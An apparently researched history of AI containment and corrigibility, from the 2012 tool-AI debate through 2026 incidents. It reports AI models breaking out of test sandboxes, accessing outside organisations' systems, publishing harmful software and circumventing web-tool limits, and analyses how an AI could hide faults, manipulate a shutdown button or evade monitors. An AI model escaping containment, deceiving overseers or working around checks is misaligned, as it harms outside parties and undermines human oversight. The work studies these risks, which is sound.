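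This is Yudkowsky's best argument against tool AI, because it doesn't require the program to want anything or deceive anyone. A powerful search can make the omission worse. Suppose the program considers a billion plans, and 1,000 of them, or one in a million, would cause a serious harm that the display leaves out. If ignoring the harm makes those plans cheaper or faster, they will tend to rise to the top of the list, so the plan that people see is much more likely to be harmful than one picked at random. Another reader noticed that a program able to summarise such plans for humans would itself need a great deal of intelligence, and nobody would be checking its summaries.

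Karnofsky answered that ordinary developers deal with these difficulties all the time. He could not have made sense of the raw calculations in Google Maps either, but its makers had built a display that let him understand the result. They had done this by trial and improvement, which he thought was faster and safer than proving everything beforehand. Yudkowsky objected that Google Maps was far less complex than a human brain. He said that even the program that won the Netflix Prize for predicting which films people would like was a blend of 107 methods, and that its predictions would be much harder to explain than the results in Google Maps. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of explaining them. He later wrote that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about a technology whose details nobody knew, and that he saw no clear way to settle the matter.

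Karnofsky had the stronger argument about method. Testing a program that cannot act is a sensible way to learn about it, and the reply does not show that a theory is safer if nobody has tested it. But he was wrong to treat a program's output as trustworthy because the program had no motive to deceive. The testing he recommended depends on people recognising bad plans, so it becomes less reliable as the plans become too complicated for them to understand.

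Muehlhauser raised a practical objection in a separate reply that July. Even if the first six teams to develop advanced AI were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could build an agent, because agents are more useful. He acknowledged that Karnofsky had not claimed tools would solve the whole problem, and agreed that a Friendly AI team might use them in its research if it found a safe way to. The objection applies equally to the Institute's own plan, since a seventh team could also ignore a finished theory of Friendliness.

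Karnofsky later helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and the podcast Clearer Thinking now introduces him as an Anthropic employee working on the company's safety policy. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was among those who commented on Karnofsky's 2012 draft.

Developers now routinely turn language models that answer questions into agents by adding a program that carries out the commands the model writes. Karnofsky wanted to leave out this step, which has proved easy both to omit and to add. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider the move towards agents dangerous and propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals in it.

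## Boxing in the Institute's papers, 2010 to 2013

Between 2010 and 2013, writers associated with the Institute began to recommend boxing as a temporary precaution, but they still denied that a box could hold a superintelligence. In those years the Institute also hired more researchers, wrote more for academics and changed its name.

### New staff and a new name

The Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), introduced by its president, Michael Vassar, made public research a top priority for 2011 and 2012. The Institute expected publications to increase its credibility, which would help it raise money and recruit researchers. If donations stayed level, it would invite four to eight more research associates. With another $500,000, it would also hire two full-time researchers. According to *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program*, research associates received no salary, but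 the Institute might pay for them to present relevant work at conferences.

Muehlhauser became executive director later in 2011, within nine months of first contacting the Institute. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he said that Vassar was starting a medical company and would keep his title but take no salary. Shulman, who had written several papers as a volunteer, had become a paid researcher at the end of the summer.

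Before he joined, Muehlhauser had urged the Institute to publish in mainstream journals. He changed his mind within weeks of moving to the San Francisco Bay Area. Journals took four months to two years to publish a paper, he said, and authors spent dozens of hours polishing sentences after working out the main ideas. He still estimated that 30 to 40 papers needed someone to write them up. The Institute's researchers and associates published only five peer-reviewed papers from 2000 to 2011. They expected to publish at least eight in 2012, but delays pushed many of these into 2013.

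In its *December 2012 Newsletter*, the Institute announced that it had enough supporters to "pivot to research" and would spend a much larger share of its money on research in 2013. It had just sold the Singularity Summit, its annual conference, to Singularity University, a separate organisation. The two had similar names, so the Institute agreed to change its own. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013).

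### Silence in 2010

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues summarised the Institute's case in a few pages and did not mention boxing. They described the problem of Friendly AI as finding, among all possible minds, one that prefers to be Friendly, rather than creating "an extra conscience module that constrains the AI despite its preferences". This repeats Yudkowsky's 2001 argument against restraints inside the program.

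The authors thought programmers might be able to guarantee what an AI was trying to do, even if not the result. Their example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Nobody could tell from its program that it would win, but inspecting the program might show that it was searching for winning positions rather than losing ones.

Programmers can make such an inspection before they switch the machine on if they wrote its goals into the code. But the authors also suggested that an AI might learn human values by watching people, asking them questions or scanning their brains, and its makers could not inspect those values until it had been running for some time. The same paper warns that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, so the learning period would be dangerous. A box is an obvious way to limit what the AI could do in that period,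 and the authors did not propose any other.

They proposed four kinds of research: on AI that keeps its goals while rewriting itself, computer emulations of human brains, models of the risks, and better institutions. They did not list containment, but they included computer security among the tools for modelling risk.

### "In the long run"

Question 4.3 of the Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* (2011) is whether people could "just keep the superintelligence in a box" and deny it Internet access. The answer gives three reasons to suspect that boxing "will not work in the long run".

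The first is that the superintelligence's makers will be strongly tempted to let it out, because it could do more of whatever they want with access to the Internet and other resources. The AI would not have to manipulate them. For example, a company whose boxed AI designs good medicines, but slowly, might connect it to a laboratory to get more of them. Vinge had made a similar economic objection in 1993, but to building rules into the AI's mind rather than to boxing it.

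The second reason is persuasion. According to the FAQ, "preliminary experiments" do not inspire confidence, and a superintelligence would find far more persuasive techniques than people can imagine. "Preliminary" is a fair description, but the answer omits that two gatekeepers had held out against Yudkowsky, which he had disclosed in 2008.

The last reason is that other laboratories would build superintelligences within "weeks or decades", and nobody could contain them all. If twenty laboratories each had an independent 95% chance of containing their AI, the chance that all of them would succeed would be 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. People could do little to prepare if the other AIs arrived within weeks, but in thirty years they could study the first AI, use its answers and perhaps agree on rules for the others.

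Rival laboratories are a problem for Friendly AI as well, since any of them could build an AI with bad goals. The Institute's plan has one advantage here, because a Friendly superintelligence that was free to act might be able to stop a dangerous rival AI, while a boxed one could only advise its keepers.

None of the three reasons shows that a box would be useless in the short run. In an earlier answer, the Institute described how developers might get by with containment for a while. Competition could lead them to use "other methods" to control AIs with undesirable motivations, and this could lead to "one risk too many" as the AIs became more sophisticated. The last phrase implies that the methods would have worked until then.

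The FAQ covers constraints inside the program separately, under question 4.4, including filters that cancel harmful actions before the machine can take them. The Institute answered "Probably not" to the question of whether programmers could build in constraints that would keep a superintelligence from harming people.

### A chapter for an academic publisher

Muehlhauser wrote *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* with his Institute colleague Anna Salamon for a book from the academic publisher Springer. As he noted in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, the chapter went through peer review, and a preprint was online by the end of March 2012.

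One of Muehlhauser and Salamon's recommendations was "differential intellectual progress", which means advancing work that reduces risk faster than work that increases it. They wanted research on AI safety to outpace research on AI capabilities, so that people would develop safe superhuman AI before they could develop arbitrary superhuman AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) quote the passage in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*.

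For this plan, whether safety research is finished before a superintelligence arrives matters more than when either happens. If safety research needs twenty more years and capability research will produce a superintelligence in fifteen, the plan fails unless somebody speeds up safety research or slows down capability research. A box that let people work safely with AIs of roughly human ability might speed up safety research, because those AIs could assist the researchers. But it could also speed up capability research by making the AIs more profitable to develop.

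### A stopgap

The Institute's most detailed discussion of boxing up to that time appeared in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox, one of the Institute's research associates. They call proposals to limit an AI's harmful effects by constraining its behaviour "misguided", but also recommend a kind of box.

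They defined the confinement problem as keeping an AI in an environment where it cannot exchange information with the outside without permission, through either official or hidden channels. They reported that some people considered this impossible, and cited Yudkowsky's experiments for the claim that a superhuman intelligence could outwit "any human gatekeeper". Those experiments consisted of five games, which cannot establish a claim about every gatekeeper.

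Their own suggestion was to ask only "safe questions", which have a fixed list of possible answers that people could check without the AI's help. In their example, a scientist has developed two possible cures for cancer and thinks they are equally likely to work, but each would take about three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first, and it replies with a single bit for each option, which leaves little room for a hidden message.

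If exactly one of the cures works, a scientist who guesses will have it after 4.5 years on average. Good advice reduces this to three years, and deliberately bad advice increases it to six. The AI can therefore do only limited harm with one answer. Still, many cancer patients would die in three extra years, so Yampolskiy and Fox went too far when they wrote that its help would "in no way change the outcome". The AI would also gain influence if a laboratory let it decide the order of all its projects, since the order may determine which technologies exist first. It could not suggest a third cure that nobody had thought of, which is the sort of help that would make a superintelligence worth building.

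They wanted a panel of trained experts to check that each question was safe. They thought the panel would reduce the risk while the AI was less intelligent than people, but could guarantee nothing afterwards. Complete isolation is impossible because even the tiny electric currents that run the AI have some effect on the outside world. They concluded that any box might fail against a superintelligence, but might be useful as a "stopgap measure" until one arrived.

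For the period after that, they challenged researchers to design a safety mechanism that would still work after an AI had redesigned itself thousands of times. They did not think a rule or constraint could do this, and wrote that "the AI must want to cooperate". Ideally, each version would also prove to outside examiners that it was safe and that its next upgrade would be safe too.

They acknowledged that nobody knew how to do this. One obstacle was Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose an AI accepts only what it can prove in a formal system *T*, and its successor will also use *T*. To trust the successor completely, the AI would have to prove, for every statement *A*, that if *T* proves *A* then *A* is true. Löb's theorem shows that a system like *T* can prove this only for the statements it already proves. The AI therefore cannot endorse its successor's reasoning in general,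 even though the successor reasons exactly as it does.

This makes the stopgap more important than the word suggests. If the permanent solution is ready before a superintelligence arrives, a box has to last only until then. If it isn't, people will have only the box, which Yampolskiy and Fox expected to fail at that stage. They therefore also wanted to restrict the research itself. They proposed review boards, like those for medical experiments, which could supervise research into general AI, limit its funding or ban it. One of their precedents was the set of rules for genetic engineering that biologists drew up at Asilomar in the 1970s, which included keeping dangerous organisms contained in laboratories. Yudkowsky had argued against such review boards in 2001, so the paper departs from the Institute's earlier position on them.

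### The survey of responses

Researchers in several places published technical papers on confinement in these years. Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the Institute, and Yampolskiy reviewed the field in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey of more than 250 works. An early draft they shared also listed Muehlhauser as an author, but the final version did not. The Institute published the survey itself in 2013, explaining in a notice that 60 pages was too long for a journal, but the journal *Physica Scripta* published a version in December 2014.

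Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposals into changes to society, external constraints on an AI, and features of its internal design. They described a consensus that external constraints might buy time with less advanced AIs but were "useless against truly superintelligent ones". Yudkowsky wrote two of the six works they cited on the difficulty of constraining a much more intelligent AI, so the consensus was partly the Institute's own earlier opinion.

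They also described checks that keepers could add to a box. One is to mix test questions, whose answers people already know, with questions they want answered. If an AI lies in a tenth of its answers and cannot tell them apart, the chance that it gets through thirty test questions without lying is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, about 4%. If it can recognise the test questions, it will pass every time. Keepers could also give the same problem to several different AIs and compare the answers, or leave something tempting in a place the AI is forbidden to enter.

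Under another proposal, people would supervise an AI slightly more intelligent than themselves, which would supervise a slightly more intelligent one, and so on up to a superintelligence. Each supervisor would have to judge the next AI correctly. If a chain had ten supervisors and each was 95% reliable, the whole chain would work about 60% of the time. Sotala and Yampolskiy suspected that the proposal replaced the problem of building one safe AI with a harder problem involving many.

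Their verdict on boxing was more favourable than anything the Institute had published before. They thought it had value as "a first line of defense", and listed it among the most promising approaches for the medium term. For the long term, they preferred AIs that learn human values or have human-like minds. They suggested developing cheap, ready-made confinement software for projects that might create a general AI without expecting to. Such a project would probably have spent little on security, but its AI might still be limited enough for the software to contain it.

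They were "somewhat cautious" about this recommendation because the software might give developers a false sense of security. A team might run a basic confinement program and feel it had done its duty. They also warned that a box works much less reliably on an AI whose designers did not plan for one.

This is a better objection to a partial safeguard than that it may fail. Let *g* be the chance that an AI has dangerous goals and *h* the chance that a box holds such an AI. The chance of disaster is then *g*(1 − *h*). If *g* is 20% and *h* is only 10%, the box reduces the chance of disaster from 20% to 18%. That is still not safe, but a cheap program that removed two percentage points would be well worth having. If developers relied on the box and took less care over the AI's goals, though, *g* might rise. Once it passed about 22%, they would have been safer without the box. Sotala and Yampolskiy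 did not estimate how careless a box would make people, and the effect probably varies between projects.

### What the staff thought of boxing

Shulman gave the clearest account of opinion inside the Institute in an online comment of about January 2013. Although he had released the AI in his own game, he wrote that he still supported "boxing/capacity controls of some kinds" for AIs that act independently. He expected these controls to work better on only modestly superintelligent systems, but they seemed to him to require few resources and he thought they might help with a wider range. He added that "most everyone" he had talked to about it agreed, both at the Institute and at its frequent collaborator, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

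This is only Shulman's report of private conversations, and he did not say how many people he had asked. "Capacity controls of some kinds" is broad enough to include measures that few people would oppose, such as limiting an AI's computing power. Still, Shulman was on the staff and knew the people involved. He was also an author of the 2010 paper that never mentions boxing, so the omission should not count as a rejection.

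Shulman's comment is consistent with the FAQ. The FAQ is about whether people can "just" keep a superintelligence in a box, meaning whether a box is enough, while Shulman was considering whether a box is worth adding to other precautions. Yampolskiy and Fox held that a box is not enough but is still worth adding. The Institute's strategic plan applies the same reasoning to safety in general, comparing AI to a bridge into which engineers build "extra safety measures".

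Since 2001, the Institute had mainly asked whether a box was enough, because it was arguing with people who proposed to rely on one. When its researchers began writing for academics and reviewing other people's proposals, they had to say what each proposal was good for. Much of the apparent change in the Institute's position comes from this change of question. The FAQ was still misleading as practical advice. Question 4.3 gave three reasons why boxes fail and no reason to build one, although most of the staff apparently thought a box was worth having.

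There may also have been some real change of opinion. In 2001 Yudkowsky had written that an unfriendly superintelligence was probably a total loss even in a sealed basement, which would make boxing it almost useless. Shulman thought that boxing might help even with some superintelligent systems. But Yudkowsky did not adopt Shulman's view in the 2010 paper or in his reply to Karnofsky on tool AI.

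The Institute's approval of boxing also had little effect on its research plans. When someone asked Muehlhauser what a mathematician as able as Terence Tao could do for the Institute, he listed open problems, none of which concerned containment. They included how an AI could keep the same goals as its understanding of the world changed, and how it could make good decisions while able to rewrite its own code.

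## From containment to corrigibility, 2014 to 2026

In 2013 the Institute wanted an AI that would keep the same goals while rewriting itself. Such an AI would also protect any mistake its makers had put into those goals. In 2014 the Institute's researchers began studying how to build an AI that accepts correction, a disposition they called corrigibility.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) presented *Corrigibility* at a workshop in Austin, Texas. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky worked at the Institute, and the fourth author, Stuart Armstrong, at the Future of Humanity Institute. They defined a corrigible AI as one that at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off, and preferably helps. It does not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure breaks, the AI repairs it or at least reports the fault, and any new AI or subsystem it builds must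 be corrigible too. The authors thought failing to achieve this was reason enough to give up on a project.

Much of this resembles the cooperative safeguards of 2001, but those depended on the AI's goals still being good. "Corrigibility" (2015) examines what would make an AI accept correction when its goals are already wrong.

"Corrigibility" rejects two easy answers. One is to make the AI uncertain about its goals, so that it keeps learning from people. The paper's example is an AI told to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by saying that they are dissatisfied. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants please people more, but it would still resist being switched off while it drugged them. More learning would not fix this, because the programmers' mistake was in how they told it to learn.

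The other is to subtract points for deception. But an AI that still gained from misleading its programmers would look for ways to influence them that the definition of deception did not cover. The paper compares the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. It calls it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", an objection that also applies to relying on a box.

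### Two sets of goals and a button

Soares and colleagues studied a simplified version of the problem, in which an imaginary AI has a shutdown button. The AI has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and it always picks the action with the highest expected number. It takes one action, observes whether the programmers press the button, and then takes a second action.

The programmers have written one utility function for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the AI shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, but never tries to prevent or cause the press. It should build other machines only if they also obey the button. In all other respects, it should do its normal work.

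The obvious method is to use the first function if nobody presses the button and the second if somebody does. Suppose an AI runs a warehouse, and a day's work is worth 100 points to it. Its programmers have noticed something odd, and if it behaves openly there is a 40% chance that they will press the button. By hiding the fault, it can reduce this to 10%. By staging a false alarm, it can raise it to 90%. Either trick takes time, so the day's work is then worth only 95 points. The AI's expected score depends on how many points the programmers give it for shutting down:

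| Points for shutting down | Behaves openly | Hides the fault | Stages a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 140 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

If the AI gets no reward for shutting down, being open about the fault earns it 0.6 × 100 = 60 points and hiding the fault earns it 0.9 × 95 = 85.5, so it hides the fault. If it gets 200 points for shutting down, it does best by frightening its programmers into pressing the shutdown button. It behaves openly only if the reward for shutting down is between 85 and 101 points.

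That range shrinks as the AI gets better at deception. If each trick takes one point of work rather than five, the reward must be between 97 and 100.2. Soares and colleagues proved in general that an AI of this kind will give something up to avoid the button if the reward is too low, and to have it pressed if the reward is too high.

Even a perfectly chosen reward would not stay right for long. If the warehouse wins a contract that makes the day's work worth 1,000 points, a reward of 100 for shutting down becomes far too low, and the AI again has a reason to hide the fault.

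### Making the AI indifferent

The authors therefore looked for a reward that adjusts itself, which Armstrong had suggested five years earlier in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. This would hardly restrain a very intelligent AI, which would only have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

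In the 2015 version, the AI receives a correction whenever someone presses the button. Let *N* be the score it expects from normal work if nobody presses the button, and *S* the score it expects on the shutdown function if somebody does. Both depend on its first action. The correction is *N* − *S*. If the chance of a press is *p*, the AI's expected score is

(1 − *p*)*N* + *p*(*S* + *N* − *S*) = *N*.

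The chance that someone presses the button no longer affects the AI's score, so the AI gains nothing by changing it. In the warehouse, behaving openly is now worth 100 points and either trick is worth 95, whatever the programmers decide, so the AI behaves openly. Once someone has pressed the button, later actions can't change the correction, so the AI can improve its score only by shutting down as well as possible.

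This is an elegant solution to part of the problem. It removes the AI's motive to resist, which no box can do. But Soares and colleagues found that it fails in two other ways.

The first failure concerns the machines that the AI builds. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery and can make the machines stop when someone presses the button. Leaving this feature out would raise the value of its normal work from 100 to 101 points. If someone then pressed the button, the AI would lose 1,000 points on the shutdown function because of the damage done by the runaway machines. It leaves the feature out anyway, because the correction grows to cover the loss. It expects 100 points with obedient machines, whether or not anyone presses the button, and 101 with disobedient ones, since a press would give it −1,000 + 1,101 = 101. "Corrigibility" proves that the AI will make this choice however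 small the gain and however large the damage.

In the second failure, the AI chooses its first action as though it were certain that nobody would press the button. In the paper's example, it receives 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so watching the coin has an expected score of 5. It could instead build a small mechanical arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. The AI therefore builds the arm, and on tails it shuts down and receives the same 10 points as compensation.

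A coin and an arm are harmless, but by the same reasoning, an AI that wanted an outcome with one chance in a thousand would take the gamble and arrange to be shut down in the other 999 cases. If it could not reach the button, it might commit itself to do damage whenever it did not get the outcome it wanted, so that people would press the button for it. It would also have a reason to interfere with people likely to press the button after news it considered good.

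"Corrigibility" suggests that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the second failure. It offers less hope of fixing the first, because the method works by compensating the AI for what it loses. Armstrong's own version avoids the first failure, but an AI using it acts as if it held false beliefs and accepts bad bets.

Even if the combination succeeded, the programmers would still have to define "shutting down". An AI on one computer can save its state and cut the power. But if an AI is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the site safely might keep part of the AI running for days. The programmers also could not tell the AI to preserve the shutdown button above all else, because it might then use enormous resources to check repeatedly that the button worked.

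Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was "wide-open" and that a solution might have to abandon utility functions. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a later explanation for general readers, presents their results as direct consequences of maximising expected utility, with no special assumptions about shutdown. The results are therefore hard to dispute for an AI that maximises expected utility, but they do not apply to one that doesn't consistently maximise anything.

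The paper also weakens the case for containment less than its remark about resisting creators suggests. It is better to build an AI that doesn't want to resist, but the paper offers no working method for doing so, and a developer without a corrigible design may still want to contain its AI.

### An AI that wants to be switched off

Some later writers tried to turn one of the failures into a safeguard. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If it had access to its own off button, it would press it. If it learned to escape human control, it would use that ability to shut itself down rather than to harm anyone, and the shutdown would warn people that it had become dangerous. Jaan Tallinn had hoped in 2011 for tripwires of this sort.

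In the warehouse example, this AI is in the bottom row of the table, where it does better by staging a false alarm. Goldstein argues that the danger of manipulation is not so serious. That is plausible if the AI can always reach the button, since pressing it is easier than frightening anyone. But such an AI will press the button before doing any work. To get work out of it, people have to keep the button out of its reach for a time, so the method then depends on a form of containment.

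Work on the original problem has also continued. At a workshop in Singapore in January 2026, Nayebi (2026) restated the five requirements from 2015 and argued that corrigibility is a more neutral aim than trying to specify everything people value. This neutrality is its main attraction, because people who disagree about what an AI should do can still agree that somebody should be able to stop it, although they may disagree about who that should be.

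### The box as a backup

Yudkowsky described what he thought a box was good for in a series of pages he wrote between about 2015 and 2017 for Arbital, a website for explaining difficult subjects. He gave containment a clearer role in these pages than in anything he had published before.

The governing rule, set out in Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, is that developers should design an AI so that it and people never come into conflict. If they think an AI is not ready for the internet, they should first ask how to build one that would not misuse a connection if it got one, and only then leave it disconnected as a fallback. Yudkowsky compared the disconnection to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts, but no engineer plans a meltdown just because the shell is there.

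Yudkowsky still expected developers to build the shell. He wrote that however strong a design seemed, "we'd probably still be wise to airgap an AI under development", which means keeping its computers physically disconnected from any network. This is compatible with the basement passage in the 2001 book, since an AI under development may be well short of superintelligence, but readers of that book would not have learned that he wanted the AI kept off networks.

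Yudkowsky objected to relying on the box because an AI with a task searches through possible actions for one that works. If it would do better outside the box, it will also search for a way out, and its makers are then hoping that it finds none. They can block only the routes they have thought of. He pointed out that any route a person can give as an example is one that people can anticipate.

This argument is stronger than the one from the AI-box experiments because it doesn't rely on anyone's powers of persuasion. Its strength depends on how much better the AI is at finding ways out than the people who check the box. A weak AI may find only routes that its keepers have already closed.

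Yudkowsky also wrote that if an AI tries to escape and fails, people should find out which of their assumptions was wrong rather than congratulate themselves on the box. This gives the box a second use as a detector, though he did not develop this idea. A failed attempt may be the first reliable sign that the AI's goals are not what its makers intended.

He recommended that designers pretend the disconnection does not exist, or that it will fail on Tuesday. This is a sensible answer to Sotala and Yampolskiy's earlier worry that confinement software would make developers careless. Following the advice takes discipline, though, because a team short of time will be tempted to rely on the box for part of its safety.

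Other pages apply the same order of preference to single safeguards. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* ranks an AI that thinks correctly about a subject first, an AI that doesn't think about the subject at all second, and trying to defeat an AI that is thinking about it in the wrong way last. A big red lever that cuts the electricity belongs to the last group. It might add a little safety if everything else had failed, but nobody should rely on it.

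Yudkowsky admitted that nobody knew how to follow the principle fully, even for a simple off switch. His example was an AI that fetches coffee, which it cannot do if someone has switched it off. If its makers also make it want the switch to exist, it will want nobody to press the switch. If they make it want the switch pressed whenever people want to press it, it will want people not to want to press it. If they make it want to shut down after a press, it may first build a helper to fetch the coffee. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore requires an AI to want the switch to keep working even when the AI can rewrite itself, a requirement the 2015 method failed.

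Arbital's *Boxed AI* describes a different central difficulty with boxing, which is finding a channel that the AI cannot use to manipulate its operators but that still carries information important enough to change the course of events. Yudkowsky thought people might safely learn from a boxed AI whether a particular theorem has a proof in standard set theory. The answer is a single bit that a mechanical check can confirm, but he knew of no way to use such answers to save the world.

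Yudkowsky's standard for a useful boxed AI is very high, since one that helped design a better battery would be worth having even if it did not save the world. He set it because of the rival developers that the Institute's FAQ had mentioned in 2011. He thought a safe AI would be of lasting use only if it helped stop them from building dangerous ones. This argument gives a single laboratory no reason to leave its own AI unboxed.

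### The call for a halt

*AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of more than forty reasons to expect disaster, includes one entry on boxing. He wrote that boxing could work only on relatively weak AIs, because the people operating the box are not secure systems. He also thought that no plan from a superhuman AI could be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before using it. *Boxed AI* had presented this problem as difficult, and he now considered it close to impossible.

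By 2022 Yudkowsky was as pessimistic about corrigibility as he was about containment. He wrote that corrigibility conflicts with the reasoning of any mind that plans to achieve things, and the Institute had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an AI that would let people shut it down.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should build superhuman AI. In March 2023, several weeks after the release of new language models had alarmed many people, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine, in "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough", that this was far too little. He noted that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, or about 30 years. He also repeated that people would not get a second try,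 because the first serious failure would kill them.

In January 2024 the Institute announced that it would now put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, which it considered very unlikely to succeed in time.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies grow AIs through training rather than write them line by line, so nobody can choose or inspect the goals an AI will end up with. They also repeat the point from Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson that tests on a weak AI reveal little about a strong one. They want an international halt, and suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without supervision.

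This is a change from Yudkowsky's position in his 2003 dispute with Hibbard over regulation. An official who enforces a limit on chips can count them and does not have to judge whether a design is Friendly. The limit is also a kind of containment, applied to the people who would build the AI.

Two of the more serious critical reviews focused on the claim that there will be no chance to learn. Clara Collier argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that the book depends on a sudden jump in ability that it hardly defends. If AIs improve gradually, people can study the failures of weaker ones and apply what they learn to the next. The philosopher William MacAskill also found an unstated jump in the argument. He thought the book relied too heavily on comparing AI training to human evolution and treated any flaw in an AI's goals as catastrophic.

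The reviewers are right that gradual progress would make evidence from weaker AIs more useful, but this doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares. A series of small steps may still include one at which an AI first becomes able to defeat its keepers, and an AI that understood this could behave well until then. Collier and MacAskill give good reasons to doubt that disaster is certain, but they don't show that testing will catch such an AI.

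### AI with internet access

Participants in the early debate assumed that developers would seal a powerful AI and then have to decide whether to let it out. Instead, companies now sell AI systems with internet access. In August 2025, Anthropic began a trial in which its AI, Claude, operated users' web browsers and asked for confirmation before risky steps such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called the company's approach the most open-eyed he had seen, but thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about the risks. These users are in effect gatekeepers, but they lack the preparation that the players in Yudkowsky's games had.

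Sealed systems remained in use mainly for testing. Developers test how well a model can attack computers with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which it has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. They usually run these exercises without an internet connection and without the released product's safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

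The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, grouped into three incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. Claude had been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

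Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rate among runs that were actually online may have been much higher, because the total includes every run in which access was possible.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as severe.

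In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had identified two recurring problems in the models themselves. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Claude went outside its exercise because the flag might be there, which fits Yudkowsky's account of intermediate aims better than the popular picture of a machine that wants freedom.

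The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a much higher rate with one of the same models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as was then their standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, and it applies to one kind of exercise with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Still, the contrast with one in 23,500 suggests that the lack of internet access accounts for much of the lower rate in the other tests. The institute no longer provides internet access by default.

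None of these cases involved a gatekeeper who gave in to an argument. Only OpenAI's required a break-out, since in the others people had left the connection open by mistake or on purpose. Yudkowsky had concentrated on how a superintelligence would defeat a well-kept box, but much weaker AIs turned out to be dangerous when people kept the box badly. That supports his distrust of human keepers, but it also means that ordinary care would have prevented most of the harm.

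The tests also depart from the rule in *Non-adversarial principle*. Anthropic runs them without the product's safeguards to measure what a model can do, and acknowledges that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The box is then the main protection rather than the backup. Developers probably cannot avoid this entirely, since testing hacking ability requires asking the model to look for ways into other computers.

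Anthropic has since added a program to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets online, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. In recent tests run inside the company's own sandbox software, reviewers found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach something outside. They did find that models had used several faulty setups, without harm to outside systems.

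On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described another group of cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

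Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had examined, so nobody can calculate how often this happened. Each of the four categories of behaviour may cover one case or many. Anthropic was still searching a larger set of transcripts, along with records of its own staff's use of Claude.

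Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Rijo reports that the suspension will last until the company has confirmed that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The monitoring blocked every case in the October report, but the company already knew about those cases, and a new kind of workaround would be a harder test.

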